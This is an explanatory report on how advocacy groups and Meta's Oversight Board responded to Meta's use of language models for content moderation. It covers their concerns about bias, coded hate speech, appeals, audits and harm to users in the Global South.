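The Oversight Board, which reviews some of Meta's moderation decisions, cautiously welcomed the March announcement. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, its co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, said language models could reduce wrongful removals, improve moderation in less widely supported languages and spare people from reading the worst material. They also warned about bias, invented information, and difficulty with sarcasm and coded language. They asked Meta to publish its test results, including results for different cultures and conflict zones, and called for regular audits of how the systems perform in practice and for people to help retrain them.

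On 1 October 2026, the Oversight Board opened an inquiry to produce guidance for the whole industry. *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) asks for public comments on six subjects, including how language models compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, when a case should go to a person, how appeals should work, and how to test and audit the systems. The Board has early, confidential access to Meta's new system. This could let the Board check claims that outsiders can't, but the public can judge its conclusions only if it publishes enough of the evidence.

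CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns against online antisemitism, told the inquiry that harmful posts can look innocent without context. Its examples include an AI-generated video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz, whose caption combines "6 million" with a juice box emoji. The emoji stands for Jews because "juice" sounds like "Jews". CyberWell also worries that systems will miss hate in usernames and audio, and that platforms will keep treating accounts with large followings inconsistently.

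The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has put more emphasis on users' ability to challenge decisions. In July, before the inquiry opened, York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, recalled the group's argument from early in the pandemic that automated moderation should be highly transparent and easy to appeal. In 2020 the group also wanted automated moderation to be temporary, but York and McSherry now accept in their title that it will last.

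Some corrections would satisfy one of these groups at the other's expense. If a platform responded to CyberWell's example with a rule that juice box emojis refer to Jews, its classifier might flag parents discussing packed lunches. Those parents would need the working appeals that the Electronic Frontier Foundation asks for, and the platform would need their appeals to discover that the rule was too broad. APC, a network that promotes internet access and rights, is more concerned about physical safety. It fears Meta's cuts will harm users in the Global South, because the company's past moderation failures have several times let online abuse quickly become offline persecution.
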